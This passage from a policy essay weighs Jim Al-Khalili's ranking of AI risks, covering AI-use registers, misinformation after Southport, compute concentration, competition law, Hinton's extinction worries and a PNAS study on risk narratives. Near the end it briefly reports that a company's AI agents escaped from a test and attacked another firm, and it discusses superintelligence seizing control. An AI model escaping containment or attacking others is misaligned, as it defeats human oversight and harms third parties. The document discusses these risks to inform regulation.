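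A register of uses would need a threshold for inclusion. Al-Khalili pointed out that AI works "unnoticed, very often behind the scenes", and a list that included every spam filter would be useless. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a public database of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. This database is closer to what he described than anything in British law, although it omits uses outside the Act's list of high-risk areas.

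### False information

In the speech, Al-Khalili treated misinformation only as a problem of social media. He named political polarisation, extremist ideas and fake news as reasons to doubt that technology had made life simpler, but he did not say that AI was making them worse. In the interview with Maskell, he said young people were "bombarded by so much information", much of it false or misleading. He had mentioned AI and jobs a moment earlier, but again he did not blame AI for misinformation. The two are more closely connected than he suggested, because machine learning systems choose what each user sees on social media.

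British law mostly doesn't regulate how those systems show legal content to adults. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause real harm, and requires platforms to deal with illegal content. Someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith commits no offence, and a platform may lawfully show that rumour to millions of people. This happened in the summer of 2024, when false claims about the man who had murdered three girls in Southport helped to set off riots. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in July 2025 that the Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. The committee wanted platforms to stop promoting claims that fact-checkers had found misleading, and it wanted AI-generated content to carry visible labels. Labels would help with fabricated pictures,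 but not with the Southport rumour, which people could spread without AI.

### A few companies

The concern Al-Khalili left out of the speech is the one best supported by data. The top three models in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's November 2026 ranking all came from American companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of computing power among the 
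machines it studied, which developers use to train such models, rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three-quarters of the total computing power was in the United States and 15% in China.

Rankings change quickly, and the three leaders compete hard. Chinese companies also publish strong models that anyone can download and run, though these are some months behind the best. No company has a monopoly, but Al-Khalili's fear in 2018 was about a few firms, and competition among three or four of them does not give anyone else a say in what they build. Ownership of the computers matters more than the ranking in any one month, because a university or a small country can't train a leading model without them.

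Competition law can deal with some of this. Since 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to give a company "strategic market status" if it has entrenched power in a digital activity, and then set rules for its conduct. It gave Google this status for its search business in October 2025. The decision covered the AI summaries in search results but not Gemini, Google's separate assistant. If the authority added Gemini later, it could require Google to treat customers and rivals fairly. But a country needs safety law to decide whether Google should train a more dangerous model, because the authority's powers are not designed for that.

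### Does control come before extinction?

Unlike Al-Khalili, Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, considers existential risks more serious than short-term ones, because a superintelligence that wanted control would probably be impossible to stop. His short-term worries, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, are deep fakes, job losses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Al-Khalili shares most of them. Hinton has argued that countries and companies should pause development until they agree on safety measures.

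The two men may be using different measures. Al-Khalili spoke of the "more immediate" risks, but a more immediate risk is not necessarily a worse one. People are already suffering from present harms. Extinction is uncertain but would be permanent, whereas a bad law on driverless cars can be repealed. Al-Khalili gave no probabilities, so his ranking depends on takeover being distant, which was the weaker part of his case. If takeover is only years away, governments would have to prepare for it now while also dealing with present harms.

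Some critics of the 2023 statement had another reason for putting control first. They argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, an argument Al-Khalili has not used. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in the journal PNAS. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, then said how they felt about various risks.

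People who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe but stayed as concerned as before about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. If the critics were right, concern about those harms should have fallen. Participants generally worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction, and Al-Khalili ranks the two in the same order.

This is good evidence about the public, because the sample was large and the test was direct, but it is weaker evidence about governments. It is easy to say you are concerned, and a person can worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time for debate and a regulator has limited staff. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of news coverage. Talk of extinction could still crowd out other work in a ministry, but showing that it does would now require evidence from ministries.

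Crowding out matters less when one rule addresses both human responsibility and the threat from AI itself. In an undated panel in The Conversation, one contributor argues that since humans write, fund and regulate AI, any threat "would appear to be human, not machine". Another, Seyedali Mirjalili, professor of AI at Torrens University Australia, calls militarisation the clearest path to an existential threat. A requirement that humans supervise weapons would satisfy both, because it keeps commanders answerable for deaths and prevents AI systems from using force independently.

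A duty to report serious incidents would work in a similar way. If companies had to report every dangerous fault, officials would learn that a model of car misjudges cyclists in the rain. They would also learn, without waiting for a victim to go public, that a company's agents had escaped from a test and attacked another firm, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Companies could use the same form for both kinds of incident, and nobody would need to settle how likely extinction is before requiring the reports.

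Other rules force a choice between guarding against AI takeover and limiting the power of a few companies. A government mainly afraid of takeover might let only a handful of licensed laboratories build the most powerful models, since a few companies are easier to inspect than hundreds. It might also ban developers from releasing models for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Both measures would strengthen the few companies that Al-Khalili warned about in 2018. A government mainly afraid of those companies would want more developers and more open models, but this would create more places where something could go wrong. Al-Khalili has not said which policy he would prefer. His ranking suggests the second, but he has also called since 2018 for stronger regulation, which small developers usually find harder to afford than Google does.
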